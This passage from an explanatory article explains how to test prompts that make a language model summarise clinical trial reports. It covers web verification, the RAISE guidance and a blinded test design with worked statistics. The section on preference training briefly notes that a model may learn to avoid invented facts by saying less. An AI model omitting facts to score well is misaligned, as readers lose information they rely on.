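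Searching the web to verify what a model has written may have a larger effect. Boulanger reports that in MedROAD V2, an earlier version of the system, mandatory web verification reduced hallucination from about 10% to about 3%. Invented citations fell by 85% to 95% and errors in drug doses by 50% to 60%, but responses took three to five times as long. Two physicians assessed 50 cases in the evaluation of V2. If the rates of 10% and 3% come from those cases, hallucination fell from about five cases to one or two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

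Web verification also needs limits in evidence synthesis. It can confirm that a cited trial exists, but a summary of three supplied trials shouldn't include facts from a fourth trial found in the search.

Developers can also use preference training to make a model's summaries more accurate. They give the model pairs of summaries of the same patient record, with one marked as better, and adjust the model so that it assigns a higher probability to the better one. The worse summary might include a diagnosis that the patient never had, or leave out an allergy. If the worse summary always contains an invented fact and never an omission, the model may learn to avoid errors by saying less. Most people who write prompts can't retrain a model, and they would still need to check its output if they could.

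### What Cochrane and its partners advise

Cochrane's *Setting the standards for responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* explains that four organisations support the RAISE framework (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). Their *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* holds review authors ultimately responsible for their work, including the decision to use AI.

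People from Cochrane, Campbell and an international group on automating reviews started RAISE, and more than 30 authors later joined them, according to a presentation for the US National Academies. Slides by Thomas list three documents: recommendations for each role in a review, guidance on building and evaluating AI tools, and guidance on choosing and using them.

Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy and research integrity, says that under the guidance on choosing tools, reviewers should consider what a tool is for, where its training and test data came from, and whether it performs well enough. They also need to know whether their team can use it properly and whether its documentation and licence are adequate. Acceptable performance depends on how much harm an error could do and how closely people will check the output.

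The guidance also grades common uses of AI. Cochrane explains that the grade affects what authors have to report. They must disclose a use graded as acceptable and briefly justify it. If the grade requires human verification, they must also describe how they verified the output.

Nested Knowledge, a company that sells software for systematic reviews, has summarised the April 2026 version. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* is an unofficial interpretation by a company with a commercial interest, so reviewers should read the original before relying on it. Its advice for the tasks closest to the three-step prompt is:

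| Part of the prompt | Closest task in RAISE | Advice, according to Nested Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Table of results in step 1 | Data extraction | Have people check for hallucinations and missing data, and evaluate the tool on the topic of the review |
| Limitations in step 2 | Critical appraisal | Use AI only to supplement human appraisal and validate it within the review, because the risk of hallucination is high |
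| Conclusion about all the trials | Summary across several studies | Not recommended |
| Combined estimate | Quantitative synthesis | Not acceptable with a language model |

The last two rows rule out much of what people want from the prompt. According to Nested Knowledge, this is because synthesis means deciding whether studies can validly be combined and testing how robust the result is, and a language model that summarises text does neither. For the migraine trials, a reviewer who follows this advice would use the model's table and list of limitations as notes, calculate the combined estimate in a statistics program, and write the conclusion themselves.

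For screening, extraction and appraisal, the summary describes a less demanding option. Reviewers may use AI output without checking all of it if a well-designed test within their own review first shows that the tool is adequate.

### Setting up the test

The test compares four versions, or arms, on the same sets of trial reports:

| Arm | What the model or checker does |
|---|---|
| Plain | The model summarises the main results and harms |
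| Step by step | The same request, with "think step by step" added |
| Three-step | The model follows the full prompt |
| Three-step with checks | A checker applies the citation, number and claim checks to the summaries from the three-step arm and corrects them |

Because the last arm reuses the three-step summaries, any difference between it and the three-step arm comes from the checks. The checks are also worth running on the plain summaries. If they improve those just as much, the three steps might add little.

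Every prompt should include the instruction to use only the trial reports. If only the three-step prompt had it, you could mistake the effect of the instruction for the effect of the steps, which was the problem in the surgery study. The model, its settings and the order of the reports should also be the same for every prompt.

The reports should be ones nobody used while writing the prompts. They should resemble the intended work and include some awkward cases, such as trials that conflict or a report that doesn't mention harms. Before the model generates any summaries, someone who knows the subject lists the facts each summary should contain. For the migraine trials, the list would include both main results, the patients' ages and the liver events.

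A table and a list of limitations would show the raters that a response came from the three-step prompt. To keep the raters blinded, each prompt should end by asking for a summary in the same format, and the raters should see only that summary. Someone who doesn't know which prompt produced which then splits each summary into claims and shuffles the summaries. Two raters independently judge each claim against the reports, and a third person settles disagreements. The raters also mark which of the listed facts each summary omits.

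Rating errors tend to make real differences look smaller. Suppose 6.0% of claims are unsupported in one arm and 4.5% in another, and the raters catch 90% of the unsupported claims but wrongly flag 2% of the supported ones. They would record rates of about 7.3% and 6.0%, and the difference would shrink from 1.5 points to 1.3.

The results should give unsupported claims both as a share of all claims and as a number per summary. A prompt that produces shorter summaries can reduce the number per summary because they contain fewer claims, but the number of omissions will usually rise. Raters should also mark errors that could change a treatment decision, since omitting one harm can matter more than making several small mistakes about dates.

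To measure calibration, the tester saves each summary and then asks the model, in the same words in every arm, how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that the reports support every sentence. The tester can then compare these scores with the raters' verdicts using the calibration error and AUROC. If 6% of claims were unsupported and the errors were independent, about half of the summaries with 12 claims would contain at least one unsupported claim, so there would be plenty of summaries with and without errors to compare. For short factual questions, the tester can also record semantic entropy across repeated answers.

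Cost includes the model's fees and waiting time, but the most important part is usually the time people spend reading and correcting the output.

### An inconclusive result

Suppose the plain and three-step arms each produce 100 summaries of 12 claims each, or 1,200 claims per arm. The raters find 72 unsupported claims in the plain summaries (6.0%) and 54 in the three-step summaries (4.5%). The steps seem to have removed a quarter of the unsupported claims.

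If every claim were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{1200} + \frac{0.045 \times 0.955}{1200}} \approx 0.0091.$$

Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, here 1.8 points. The interval around the 1.5-point difference therefore runs from −0.3 to 3.3, which already includes zero.

Claims in the same summary are not independent, however. A model that misreads trial B may repeat the mistake in two or three sentences, and some sets of reports are harder to summarise than others. If the correlation between claims in the same summary is *ρ* and each summary has *m* claims, the variance increases by a factor called the design effect:

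$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 11 \times 0.1 = 2.1.$$

Even a correlation of 0.1 therefore widens the margin by a factor of √2.1, or about 1.45. The difference is now 1.5 points, give or take 2.6, so the true effect could range from 4.1 points fewer unsupported claims to 1.1 points more. As with trial B, the result is inconclusive.

Clustering can matter far more than this. MedROAD V3 makes a new prediction for each patient every five minutes. When Boulanger grouped those predictions by patient instead of treating them as independent, the intervals for the models' accuracy became 3.6 to 3.9 times as wide.

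### Pairing and more documents

Both prompts summarised the same reports, an advantage of the design that the calculation above does not account for. If a set of reports is confusing, both summaries will probably contain more errors than usual. Comparing the two summaries of each set removes much of that shared variation.

For each set, the tester subtracts the share of unsupported claims in the three-step summary from the share in the plain summary. If *σ<sub>A</sub>* and *σ<sub>B</sub>* are the standard deviations of those shares in the two arms, and *r* is the correlation between them across sets, the variance of the difference *d* is

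$$\operatorname{Var}(d) = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

In the example, the standard deviations are about 9.9 and 8.7 percentage points. If *r* is 0.4, the standard deviation of the difference is about 10.2 points. Dividing by √100 and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 2.0 points, compared with 2.6 without pairing. Pairing narrows the margin without requiring anything extra, but not by enough in this example.

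The other remedy is more documents:

| Sets of reports | Paired or separate | Margin around the difference of 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per arm | Separate | ±2.6 |
| 100 | Paired | ±2.0 |
| 200 | Paired | ±1.4 |
| 370 | Paired | ±1.0 |

With 200 sets, the confidence interval around a measured difference of 1.5 points would just exclude zero. But the measured difference varies from one test to another, so a test of that size would often miss a true difference of 1.5 points. About 370 sets would give an 80% chance of detecting it. At half a minute per claim, each rater would need about 74 hours to rate both arms.

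Adding sets of reports narrows the margin of error more than asking for longer summaries. Without pairing, 200 summaries of 12 claims per arm would give a margin of 1.8 points. A hundred summaries of 24 claims per arm would take just as long to rate but give a margin of 2.3 points, because extra claims about the same reports tend to add less information than claims about new ones.

The correlations of 0.1 and 0.4 are assumptions, and the real ones could be higher or lower. A pilot with 20 or 30 sets gives a rough estimate before the raters commit to a full test. The final analysis doesn't need an assumed correlation. A program can draw whole sets of reports at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test, and then recalculate the difference. Each draw must keep both summaries of a set together. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give the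 interval.

The tester should also choose one main comparison in advance, such as the plain prompt against the three-step prompt on unsupported claims. Four arms allow six pairwise comparisons per measure, and one of them may look significant by chance.

Many teams can't find 370 sets of reports or spend two weeks rating claims. With 100 paired sets, they can reliably detect only a large change, roughly from 6% of claims being unsupported to 3%. If the result is inconclusive, they can weigh the possible benefit against the extra reading time. In the example, the plain summaries averaged 0.72 unsupported claims and the three-step summaries 0.54, so even if the difference is real, the steps prevent one unsupported claim in every five or six summaries. If the longer response takes two extra minutes to read, that's about 11 minutes of reading per unsupported claim prevented. A reviewer might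 find more errors by spending that time reading the trial reports.
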